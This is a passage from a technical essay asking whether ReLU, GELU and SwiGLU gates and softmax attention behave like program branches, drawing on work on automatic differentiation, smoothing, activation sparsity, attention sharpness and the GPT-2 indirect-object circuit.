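        otherwise  return 1 + f(x − 1)
```

The program takes a number apart into its binary digits and puts it back together. For example, f(1.5) is 1 + f(0.5), f(0.5) is 0.5 · f(1), and f(1) is 1, so f(1.5) is 1.5. Since a computer stores only finitely many digits, the process always reaches x = 1, where the program returns a constant. The derivative of a constant is 0, and it stays 0 because the remaining steps only halve the result or add another constant. Automatic differentiation therefore gives a derivative of 0 for every number, although the program returns its input unchanged and the correct derivative is 1.

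A taint tracker that follows only data would fail here for the same reason. The result 1 + 0.5 · 1 consists entirely of constants, and x affects it only through the choice of branches. If the first line returns x instead of 1, the derivative becomes correct for all these numbers, and the tracker would detect the flow too. The two versions compute the same function but have different automatic derivatives, which is why UW PLSE calls automatic differentiation "fundamentally and inextricably syntactic". Even a better tool cannot solve the problem completely, because John Myhill constructed a computable function whose derivative exists but is not computable.

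Kearfott (1996), in *Automatic Differentiation of Conditional Branches in an Operator Overloading Context*, proposed a partial solution that records both sides of a branch. Away from the branch point, it uses the derivative of the selected side. At the branch point, it returns an interval that covers both derivatives. For the larger of 2 − x² and x², the slopes on the two sides of x = 1 are −2 and 2, so it returns the interval from −2 to 2. In the minimal example, the interval at x = 0 would run from 0 to 1, which at least contains the correct slope.

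For a function that jumps, Kearfott replaces derivatives with the slopes of straight lines between points. For example, a function that is −1 below zero and 1 above it has a derivative of 0 at x = 3.5, but a line from there to a point just below zero drops by 2 over a distance of about 3.5, a slope of about 0.57. Over the range from −1 to 8, his method gives the interval from 0 to 0.57, so the result reflects the jump. His formula includes the gate term for a finite change, which is the difference between the two branches' values multiplied by the slope of the condition.

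Wrong derivatives at isolated points do little harm in most applications, and UW PLSE notes that neural networks full of ReLUs work well in practice. But when a function jumps, its derivative can be correct at every point except one and still give no information about the jump.

### Smoothing the branch

One remedy for a flat threshold is to give it a slope. In *Smooth Interpretation* (2010), Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama first define the meaning of an if-statement as the selection formula, with the test equal to 0 or 1. They then replace the program's output at x with its average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution centered at x with standard deviation β.

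Smoothed in this way, the three-line program outputs the probability that a scattered input is positive, Φ(x/β), where Φ is the function in GELU's gate. With β = 5, the output is 0.92 at x = 7 and 0.08 at x = −7. The slope at 7 is now about 0.03, which correctly shows that lowering x would reduce y. Extrapolating that slope over the 14 units to −7 gives a fall of 0.42, but the smoothed program's output falls by 0.84 and the original's by 1. With β = 0.5, the output is almost exactly the original's, but the slope at 7 is practically zero again.

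The order of averaging and differentiating matters. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023) point out in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* that averaging the derivatives of many runs doesn't help with a step, because nearly all the derivatives are zero. But the average output has a nonzero slope, because moving the centre of the scattered inputs changes how many fall on each side of the threshold.

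Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama wanted to tune the settings of control programs, such as one for an automatic gear shift. Numerical search gets stuck on these programs because most small changes to a setting have no effect. Smoothing gave the search enough of a slope to succeed. The exact average that smoothing requires is usually impossible to compute, so they approximated the distribution of every variable with a mixture of normal distributions. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger combined this approximation with automatic differentiation and found that the results depended on how complex the program's branching was. Their alternative, which estimates the slope by running the program on randomly perturbed inputs, was competitive on all four of their test problems.

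Smoothing also changes the program, because 0.92 is not an output that the original can produce. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues, who work on simulations of epidemics and economies, describe a way to keep the original output. Let h be the hard threshold and s a smooth substitute, and compute

h(x) + s(x) − frozen copy of s(x)

The last two terms cancel, so the output is exactly h(x). But automatic differentiation treats the frozen copy as a constant, so the computed slope is that of s. Choosing s involves a compromise, because a steep s has almost no slope except very near the threshold and a gentle one has a weak slope everywhere. If the program uses the smooth selection itself, it must run both sides of each branch, and the work multiplies when branches are nested.

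### One conditional in three forms

A small example shows how much the construction of a conditional affects its attribution. Suppose a component should pass on a signal a = 3 if a condition c is 1, and output 0 if c is 0. Three ways of building this from arithmetic are:

- ReLU(a + 10(c − 1))
- c·a
- σ(s)·a, where s is 4.6 for "on" and −4.6 for "off"

The first two give exactly 3 and 0. The third gives 2.97 and 0.03, because σ(4.6) is about 0.99. The table compares the true effect of switching the condition with the predicted effect, which is the slope at the starting point multiplied by the change in c or s.

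| Form | Switching off: predicted | Switching off: true | Switching on: predicted | Switching on: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + 10(c − 1)) | −10 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| c·a | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| σ(s)·a | −0.27 | −2.94 | +0.27 | +2.94 |

In the ReLU form, the condition turns the output off by making the ReLU's input negative. At c = 1 the input is 3, and it falls at a rate of 10 per unit as c decreases, so the output reaches zero at c = 0.7. The slope at c = 1 therefore gives the correct change in output only down to c = 0.7, because the output stays at zero below that. At c = 0 the input is −7, so a small increase in c doesn't change the output and the slope is 0.

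Freezing the ReLU's gate gives the same two wrong predictions, because the gate, 1 or 0, is also the ReLU's slope. In the exact split from the first section, switching the ReLU off changes the signal from 3 to −7 and the gate from 1 to 0. The signal part, 1 · (−7 − 3) = −10, overestimates the drop, and adding the gate term, (0 − 1) · (−7) = +7, gives the true change of −3. When the ReLU switches on, the signal part is zero and misses the change, so the gate term accounts for the whole +3.

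In the product form, the slope with respect to c is a, which is 3 at every value of c, so both predictions are exact as long as a stays the same. If a also drops to 0 when c does, adding the two predictions gives −6, twice the true change. Freezing c as a gate instead gives the condition no credit and assigns the whole output of 3 to the signal.

The sigmoid form has the same structure, so holding σ(s) fixed also assigns no effect to the condition. At s = 4.6 the sigmoid has nearly levelled off, and the slope is 3 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.03. Multiplying this slope by the change of 9.2 in s predicts an effect of 0.27, less than a tenth of the true one. Most of the fall happens around s = 0, where the slope is 0.75, but using that slope predicts 6.9, which is too large.

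The numbers 10 and 4.6 are arbitrary, but the predictions depend on them. If the ReLU form used 100 instead of 10, its outputs for c = 0 and c = 1 would not change, but the slope would predict a fall of 100. If s moved between 10 and −10, the sigmoid form would be closer to a perfect switch, but the predicted fall would shrink to about 0.003. Larger numbers therefore make the slope overestimate the condition's effect in the ReLU form and underestimate it in the sigmoid form.

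Every slope here is the correct derivative of its formula, so these are not quite the errors that UW PLSE describes. The ReLU and product forms agree when c is 0 or 1 but differ in between. At c = 0.5, the ReLU form outputs 0 and the product form outputs 1.5. A slope at c = 1 depends on values of c just below 1, but the condition is always 0 or 1. Frozen gates are also ambiguous because someone has to decide which factor is the gate. In c·a, freezing c gives all the credit to the signal a, while freezing a gives it all to the condition c.

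## Do ReLU, GELU and gated MLPs act as branches?

Written as code, ReLU is a branch:

```
if z > 0 then return z
else return 0
```

If-conversion turns this into z times a mask that is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. So far ReLU behaves like the three-line program in the first section, but it differs at the threshold.

### ReLU has no jump

The two sides of a program branch may return unrelated values, say 3 and 17, so a tiny change in the value being tested can have a large effect on the output. ReLU's two sides meet at zero, so if z rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the mask flips from 0 to 1 but the output rises only from 0 to 0.01.

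The mask equals ReLU's slope, so treating the mask as a constant gives the true gradient everywhere except at z = 0, where the slope is 0 from the left and 1 from the right.

A frozen mask can still be wrong about larger changes. Its prediction is exact if z stays on one side of zero. If z crosses zero and ends at z′, the error is |z′|, so a change from 3 to −7 gives an error of 7, and one from 3 to −0.1 gives an error of 0.1. With an ordinary branch, even the smallest crossing of the threshold can produce an error as large as the difference between the two sides' results.

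### GELU's slope and multiplier differ

GELU(x) is x·Φ(x), so freezing its gate means treating Φ(x) as a fixed multiplier. The derivative has a second term:

slope = Φ(x) + x·φ(x)

where φ is the normal density, the bell curve whose running total is Φ. The term x·φ(x) is the gate term for a small change.

| x | Output | Frozen multiplier | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.046 | 0.023 | −0.085 |
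| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
| −0.5 | −0.154 | 0.309 | 0.133 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 0.977 | 1.085 |

At x = −1, the slope and the frozen multiplier even have opposite signs. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75, so to the left of this point a small increase in x makes the output more negative. Raising x from −1 to −0.9 changes the output by −0.007. The slope gives an estimate of −0.008, while the frozen multiplier gives +0.016.

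For a larger change in x, the frozen multiplier can give a better estimate than the derivative. If x goes from −1 to 0, the output rises by 0.159, exactly as the multiplier predicts, whereas the derivative predicts a fall of 0.083. The multiplier is always exact for a move to zero, because GELU(0) = 0 and the multiplier is therefore the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point. It gives the effect of removing the input altogether, while the derivative, which is the slope of the tangent, gives the effect of changing the input slightly. For ReLU the two lines coincide. Neither estimate is accurate for a move from −1 to 1, which raises the output by exactly 1, while the multiplier predicts a rise of 0.32 and the derivative a fall of 0.17.

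SiLU has the same property in a milder form. At z = −1 its multiplier is 0.269 and its slope is 0.072, and the two have opposite signs only when z is below about −1.28.

### A gated neuron multiplies two signals

A neuron in a SwiGLU layer has two inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe each neuron by three weight vectors. Two of them read from the residual stream and produce a gate input, here called a, and a linear input b. The neuron then adds its output vector to the stream, multiplied by

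a · σ(a) · b

The factor σ(a) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the switch. The size of the result also depends on the sizes of a and b, and its sign depends on their signs.

| Gate input a | Linear input b | SiLU(a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.858 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.858 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.269 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.269 | 0.54 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.015 | −0.03 |

When the gate is open, the sign of b determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. When a is slightly negative, adding and subtracting are swapped, but the effect is weak because SiLU never falls below −0.28. A strongly negative a nearly switches the neuron off.

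A fully on neuron is still not linear, because for large a its output is close to a·b, and doubling both inputs roughly quadruples it. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes SiLU as the β = 1 case of a family of functions called Swish, a·σ(βa). SwiGLU lies between a branch and a plain product. When β is very large, Swish approaches ReLU, a hard threshold. When β = 0, Swish is a/2, and the neuron computes a·b/2 without any switching.

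### Activation patterns as paths

The comparison with branches works best for plain ReLU layers. Take a small network with one input and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

For x below 0 both neurons are off, between 0 and 1 only the first is on, and above 1 both are. The record of which neurons are on is the activation pattern. In each of the three cases the network reduces to a linear formula, so it is equivalent to this program:

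```
if x ≤ 0 then y := 0
else if x ≤ 1 then y := x
else y := 2 − x
```

The same holds for any stack of ReLU layers. Once the pattern is known, every mask is fixed, and the masks and weight matrices multiply out into a single linear map (plus a constant, if the layers have offsets). The pattern determines this map, just as a sequence of branch outcomes determines which straight-line code runs. The network is therefore equivalent to a decision tree that tests one neuron after another and has a linear formula at the end of each path.

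Verification tools use this to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every permitted input. To prove that y never exceeds 1 in the example, a tool can treat the three cases separately, and each is an easy problem about a linear function. If x must lie between 2 and 3, both neurons are on and only one case remains. The inputs that share a pattern of on and off neurons form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Some interpretability researchers have proposed these regions, instead of single neurons, as the basic units for describing a network.

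Older experiments suggest that the mask patterns hold much of what a ReLU network learns. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (*Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, 2019) gave each neuron one weight vector for the mask and another for the signal, and found that in some settings such networks behave much like ordinary ReLU networks. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, 2020) wrote a network's output as a sum over all chains of neurons from input to output, counting a chain only if every mask along it is 1. In their experiments on two small image datasets, training changed which chains were open, and these changes were important for accuracy on new images. But both studies concern hard masks, which most current language models don't have.

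### Where the comparison weakens

An ordinary implementation of a ReLU layer computes every neuron and multiplies the inactive ones by zero. This alone is only weak evidence against comparing ReLUs to branches, since a program's branches work the same way after if-conversion.

The number of patterns is a practical obstacle. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU gates and 5,632 neurons in each MLP layer. Each layer has 2⁵⁶³² conceivable patterns, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁵. Not all of them can occur, because the layer's input has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, but far too many remain to list. A large program also has too many paths to list, but programmers cope because each test has a meaning of its own, such as whether a username exists.

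A neuron's threshold seldom has a meaning of this kind, partly because the activation function is continuous. How far a neuron is above zero usually matters more than whether it is above zero. A neuron just above zero contributes almost nothing, so two inputs just either side of a threshold produce different activation patterns but nearly the same output. In the small network, x = 0.999 and x = 1.001 both give y = 0.999.

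The linear formulas also don't extend to a whole transformer, because softmax attention and layer normalization come between the MLP layers, and neither is linear even when the pattern of active neurons is fixed. In a gated MLP, the formula fails even within a single layer. If ReLU replaces SiLU, so that each neuron is either on or off, fixing which neurons are on still leaves a sum of products a·b, which is quadratic in the input.

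### How trained models use their gates

Gerstner and Schütze looked for conditional behaviour in the weights of 12 language models. They sorted neurons into six classes by the cosine similarities between each neuron's three weight vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. An enrichment neuron, for example, writes roughly the direction it reads, a depletion neuron writes roughly the opposite direction, and an orthogonal output neuron writes a direction unrelated to either of its input directions.

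Conditional enrichment neurons are the class closest to an if-statement. Their linear input and output vectors have similar directions, while their gate vector is roughly perpendicular to both. In Gerstner and Schütze's illustration, the gate detects that the next word should be a verb, and the linear input detects the word "review". If a verb should come next, the neuron strengthens the residual stream's existing signal for or against "review". In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction that they also read, and in some early-middle layers half of them did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. This class dominated the early-middle layers in all 12 models.

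Gate and linear input vectors were nearly perpendicular in most neurons, so the condition and the value usually come from different directions in the stream, as they would in a program. But different directions can represent the same concept. In several case studies, both vectors pointed partly towards the same word. For example, a neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when its gate and its linear input both indicate that "well" is likely, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. This works because two perpendicular vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can both be fairly similar to a third, (1, 1). Requiring both inputs to be positive selects a quarter of the plane, whereas a single test selects half. The two factors therefore act together as one narrower detector, and calling only one of them the condition makes little sense.

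Another neuron in the same model shows the reversal at slightly negative gate inputs. Its weights suggest that it removes the word "again". After "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate input is slightly negative and the linear input is positive, so the neuron strengthens "again" instead. The case studies were chosen because they were easy to interpret, and all came from the last few layers, so they don't show how common the reversal is.

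Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether negative inputs turn SiLU gates off. In three models, they selected neurons whose gate inputs had a distribution far from a bell curve and replaced only the negative inputs with zero. If negative inputs meant "off", this would change very little. Changing 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and changing 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Making the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

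The damage was also concentrated in grammar. Kong and colleagues compared intervening on 1% of the selected neurons in Llama with intervening on the 40% whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, which raised perplexity by about as much. Only the first intervention caused a large drop on grammar tests. On eight other benchmarks, covering subjects such as science and common sense, the first raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points and the second by about 11. So "off" may fairly describe a negative gate input for most single neurons, but for a small group it leaves out something the model needs for grammar.

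When a gate value is positive, the model may use only the fact that the gate is on, or it may also use the value's size. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained small SwiGLU models and then suppressed large positive gate values in three ways. The table shows how much each method increased the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token). Before suppression, the loss was about 5.73 for the smaller model and 3.55 for the larger.

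| Change to large positive gate values | 9 million parameters | 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cap them | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Shrink them smoothly | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Remove them | +0.40 | +0.96 |

Capping a gate limits how far it opens without closing it, but still hurts performance. In the larger model, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, but they produced about half of the total squared gate output. The trained models therefore relied on how far the gates opened as well as on whether they opened.

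Ge and colleagues also trained models from scratch with a gate that has no open state. The gate is proportional to tanh(a)·sech(a), which is zero at a = 0, peaks at a = 0.88 and falls back toward zero for larger inputs. Negative inputs give the same values with the opposite sign. The final loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's in the smaller model and 0.12% higher in the larger, so a language model can apparently learn about as well with such a gate. Both models are tiny by current standards, and it is not yet known whether the result holds for large ones.

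If models benefited from behaving like branches, one might expect training to sharpen their gates when it can. In *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Sui and colleagues (2026) made this possible in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. They replaced SiLU with z·σ(κz) and let the sharpness κ depend on the router's score for the expert. With κ = 1, σ(κz) rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as z increases by 4.4. The same rise takes an increase of 1.8 with κ = 2.5 and 11 with κ = 0.4.

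After the first tenth of training, when κ was free to change, it rose to about 2.5 in the sharpest 5% of gates in a representative layer and fell to about 0.4 in the softest 5%. Both groups later moved back towards 1 without reaching it. This is weak evidence about which values κ would reach without constraints, because Li and colleagues restricted it to between 1/3 and 3 and penalized departures from 1. But even while the gates were moving away from 1, they did not all become sharper. The new gate improved the average benchmark score in seven of eight setups by 0.5 to 1.0 points, a modest gain, since three runs of the same setup often differed by about as much.

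*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why gated layers help that doesn't involve choosing between cases. It analyses "conditioning" in the numerical sense, which is unrelated to conditional statements. The paper studies the neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one row and one column for each training example. The entry K_ij is the dot product of two gradients, which describe how small weight changes affect the network's output for examples i and j. The condition number is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and gradient descent reduces the training loss faster when this ratio is smaller.

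Lyu and colleagues compare a two-layer ReLU network with a gated version that multiplies each ReLU by a linear signal. If x_i and x_j are the inputs and d is their number of dimensions, the gated network's kernel is approximately

K̃_ij ≈ K_ij · (x_i · x_j / d)

For random inputs, the second factor is about 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise. Gating therefore shrinks the kernel entries for pairs of different examples, which lowers the condition number from order n/d to order n/d², where n is the number of examples. Both networks have the same ReLU thresholds, so the improvement comes from the multiplication. The theorem covers only two-layer networks with random inputs, in a regime where the kernel describes training well. In experiments that included a vision transformer and GPT-2, gated models also trained faster, while the gap between training and test loss was about the same.

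### Skipping inactive neurons

When a ReLU gate outputs zero, the rest of that neuron's computation has no effect on the output, so some inference software skips it. The software must first compute all the gates, which uses one of the three matrices in a gated MLP. If a fraction s of the gates is exactly zero, the software can skip that fraction of the other two matrices, which reduces the arithmetic by a factor of 3/(3 − 2s). This factor is 2.5 when 90% of the gates are zero and cannot exceed 3.

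Most current models use SiLU or GELU, which produce few exact zeros. Software can set small values to zero, but this reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured what share of values can be set to zero while keeping 99% of a model's performance. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested, removing small gate values was no safer than removing small entries of the layer's ordinary input, even though the gate is supposedly there to switch things off. They suggest that this may change above about 30 billion parameters. The models tolerated the most removal in the product of the gate and the linear signal, but computing that product already takes two-thirds of the layer's work.

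The alternative is to train the model to produce zeros. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) take a partly trained SiLU model, set every neuron's gate to exactly zero for negative inputs, and continue training with a penalty on gate size. Kong and colleagues made the same change to only a few neurons. In a model of 0.81 billion parameters, 89% of the gates became zero and the loss was only 0.68% higher than in a SiLU model with the same amount of training. A trained model may depend on its weak negative outputs, but further training can apparently remove most of that dependence. Converting Qwen3-1.7B, a finished model from another developer, reduced performance more, lowering its average score on 12 tasks by 1.6 points.

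Actual speedups are smaller than the amount of skipped arithmetic suggests. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) attributes this partly to irregular memory access, since graphics processors (GPUs) are built for dense, regular computation. Lomeli and colleagues tested a 5.8-billion-parameter model with 90% of its gates at zero. With a standard gate, the MLP layers ran 2.06 times faster on a GPU, and the whole model ran 1.53 times faster on an ordinary processor. A gate matrix that required less computation raised these speedups to 3.31 and 1.88 times.

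These measurements are for one text at a time. When the software processes several texts together, it has to load the weights of every neuron that any of them uses. If each of eight texts used a random 10% of the neurons, together they would use 57%. Real texts share more neurons than random selection would predict, but the saving still shrinks as more texts are processed together.

Cetin and colleagues designed their software for batches. Their models use ReLU and a penalty from the start, and in a model with 2 billion parameters, an average of 24 neurons per layer were active for each token. This model processed text 20.5% faster than a conventional one, and its mean accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 49.1% for the conventional model. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) adds neuron skipping to vLLM, a widely used program for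 running language models. The skipping has a separate code path, which users turn on by choosing a target share of inactive neurons. Mixture-of-experts models already branch between whole experts, since they run only the ones the router selects.

Without the bookkeeping for parallel hardware, the procedure of Cetin and colleagues for one token amounts to this:

```
y := 0
for each neuron n
    g := x · (column n of W_gate)
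    if g > 0 then
        u := x · (column n of W_up)
        y := y + g · u · (row n of W_down)
```

The last two lines are control dependent on the test g > 0 in the ordinary sense. The amount of computation also depends on the text. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fragments of web links activated the fewest neurons, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most. In principle, someone who timed the computation could learn something about the input, as with the conditional jumps that Tiwari and colleagues removed from their processor.

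Apart from rounding, the skipping version and the dense version compute the same function and have the same gradient, but information flows through them differently. In the dense version, an inactive neuron still adds 0 · u times its row to y, so y has a data dependence on x through every neuron. The skipping version adds nothing to y for an inactive neuron, so a data-only tracker records no flow through that neuron. If every neuron in the layer is inactive, y keeps the 0 from the first line and the tracker leaves it unmarked, even though this 0 implies that none of the gate inputs was positive.

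## Does softmax competition choose one path?

An attention head takes a weighted average of the values at the positions it can read, with weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, the output is nearly the value at that position alone, much as a program takes a single branch. The comparison is weaker when the weights are spread out, because the output then blends values from many positions.

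Elhage and colleagues divided each attention head into QK and OV paths, and supported the division with a thought experiment. They imagined running a model once to record every head's attention weights, then running it again with the recorded weights instead of new ones. In the attention-only models they analysed, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so the nonlinear part of the computation is calculating the attention weights, which determine where each head reads from.

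This division can cause mistakes. Once a head has assigned a weight to a source token, what it writes from that token depends only on the token itself. Suppose a head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its QK path attends from both "in" and "at" to "keep", and its OV path promotes both "mind" and "bay" in each case. The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in one-layer models.

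Larger models may divide the work less neatly. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues approximated an attention layer of an 18-layer model with simpler units that each move one piece of information. Restricting each unit to one head usually meant that two to four times as many active units were needed for the same accuracy. They also found signs that where a model reads is linked to what it copies, but they describe all these results as preliminary.

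### The derivative of a softmax

Take one reading position, with scores a₁ to aₙ and weights s₁ to sₙ, and let each value v_k be a single number. The head's output is

y = Σ_k s_k v_k

Raising the score a_j increases s_j at a rate of s_j(1 − s_j) and reduces every other weight s_k at a rate of s_j s_k. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives

∂y/∂a_j = s_j(v_j − y)

Raising a position's score moves the output towards that position's value. Because the positions compete for weight, raising every score equally leaves the weights unchanged, so the output's slopes with respect to the scores add up to zero.

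The slope is nearly zero for a position with little weight, because s_j is small. It is also nearly zero for a position with almost all the weight, because y is then almost equal to v_j. Let m be the weighted average of the other positions' values. The derivative becomes

∂y/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j)(v_j − m)

The factor s_j(1 − s_j) is 0.25 when the weight s_j is one half, but only about 0.01 when s_j is 0.01 or 0.99. If only a_j changes, the head computes s_j·v_j + (1 − s_j)·m, which is the selection formula for a converted branch. The weight s_j is a sigmoid of a_j minus the combined score of its competitors, so the head behaves like the sigmoid conditional described earlier.

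The table compares a close contest with one that has a clear winner.

| Position | Value | Close contest: score | Weight | Slope | Clear winner: score | Weight | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | −1.19 | 10 | 0.9998 | −0.0009 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |

When there is a clear winner, the output's slope with respect to every score is close to zero, even though a large change in a score can still change the output. If the third score rose from 0 to 15, the output would go from 1.0 to 9.9, while extrapolating from the slope gives a rise of only 0.006. The slope with respect to a value is its weight, which is almost 1 for the winner. The gradient of a confident head therefore shows what it copied but almost nothing about why it read from that position.

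### How sharp is the selection?

Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so a position needs a larger lead when it has more competitors. If all the competitors have equal scores, these are the leads that give one position 90% of the weight:

| Number of positions | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 |
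| 1,000,000 | 16.0 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general limit in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If a head's scores across n positions differ by at most δ, no attention weight can exceed e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. They proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary keeps each head's scores within a fixed range. Every head that reads the whole input must therefore spread its attention out on long enough inputs, however sharp it is on short ones.

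They also trained a model with a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. By contrast, a program that compares each item with the largest so far works on a list of any length. Sharpening the softmax when the weights were too even raised accuracy on 1,024 items to only 57.7%. Selecting only the highest-scoring item can even reduce accuracy, because that item is sometimes the wrong one.

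When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.69 and varied from 2.28 to 14.78. With the average gap, a head that reads 4,000 positions can give at most 7% of its weight to any one of them, even if all the others have the lowest score. With the largest gap, the limit is above 99%. They suggest that the gaps stay modest partly because the slope vanishes once a head is sharp, so training no longer pushes the losing scores down.

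A head can also concentrate its weight too narrowly. According to *SSA* (2025), one unusually large input can draw nearly all of a head's weight, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when attention spreads out. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and produce the four-digit code of the one that answers a query. They then enlarged the collection and measured how much of one attention layer's output came from the right document.

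| Documents | Share of output from the right document | Size of the layer's output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 47.5 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 45.4 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.0 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 36.9 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.2% |

With 10,000 documents, the layer still writes about two-thirds as much into the residual stream as it does with 500, but nearly all of it comes from the wrong documents. The scores get worse more slowly than the weights. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in this layer still ranks the right document first for a third of the queries, but fewer than a fifth of the answers are correct.

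One remedy is to multiply every score by b·log N, where N is the number of documents and b is a constant. If the right document's original score is Δ higher than those of N equal competitors, its weight becomes about 1/(1 + N^(1 − bΔ)), which does not shrink with N when bΔ > 1. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites a theoretical result that scaling with log N is necessary to keep attention sharp. In the experiment with 10,000 documents, this scaling raised the share of correct answers from 0.2% to roughly 17%, even though the right document still received only 1.9% of the layer's attention.

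Gollapudi and colleagues also tried hard selection, keeping only the 256 documents with the highest attention scores available to the later layers. This gave 18.8% correct answers, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built from the same base model. Hard selection limits how far attention can spread because the discarded positions have a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gets a similar limit by replacing softmax with entmax, which can produce exact zeros. But *DashAttention* (2026) points out that the spreading can return if a method combines the softmax weights of several heads before it selects positions.

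### Which name does GPT-2 copy?

Jermyn and colleagues observe that when a model answers a multiple-choice question, the important reasoning is in choosing which answer to attend to. The best-studied example of such a choice is the indirect-object task, which uses sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes these sentences with the name that occurs only once.

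They identified a circuit of 26 heads, with three main stages:

1. At the second "Bob", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads read this information from the second "Bob" (the S stands for the subject of the sentence).
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to "Alice" and copy the name to the output.

The name movers' OV paths copy almost any name. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name and passed it through a name mover's OV matrix, as if the head had attended only to that position. The same name was among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Whether the model outputs "Alice" therefore depends mainly on where these heads attend.

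Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only one connection, to find out what directs the name movers' attention. They first recorded the model's activity on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence, taking one head's output from the three-name version and holding every other head's output at its original value, and recorded the queries the name movers computed. In a final run on the original sentence, they replaced only those queries and let the rest of the model run as usual.

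They measured the effect on the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Alice" minus its score for "Bob". It averages 3.56 in the unaltered model. Four heads, called the S-inhibition heads, caused a substantial drop when patched in this way. With all four patched at once, the name movers attended more to the first "Bob" and less to "Alice". The values they read were the same as in the original run, so the different result came from the attention weights. The S-inhibition heads therefore have a control-type influence, since they affect which name the name movers copy without changing the names themselves.

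Wang and colleagues did not patch the name movers' values, which appeared simply to copy the input tokens, or their keys, which they thought unlikely to carry much information about the task. However, Chen and colleagues, using a method that needs only a single run and no patching, also assigned this connection to the queries. They found related signs of the mechanism in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

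The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the heads' whole output with the same heads' output on altered sentences. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
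| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

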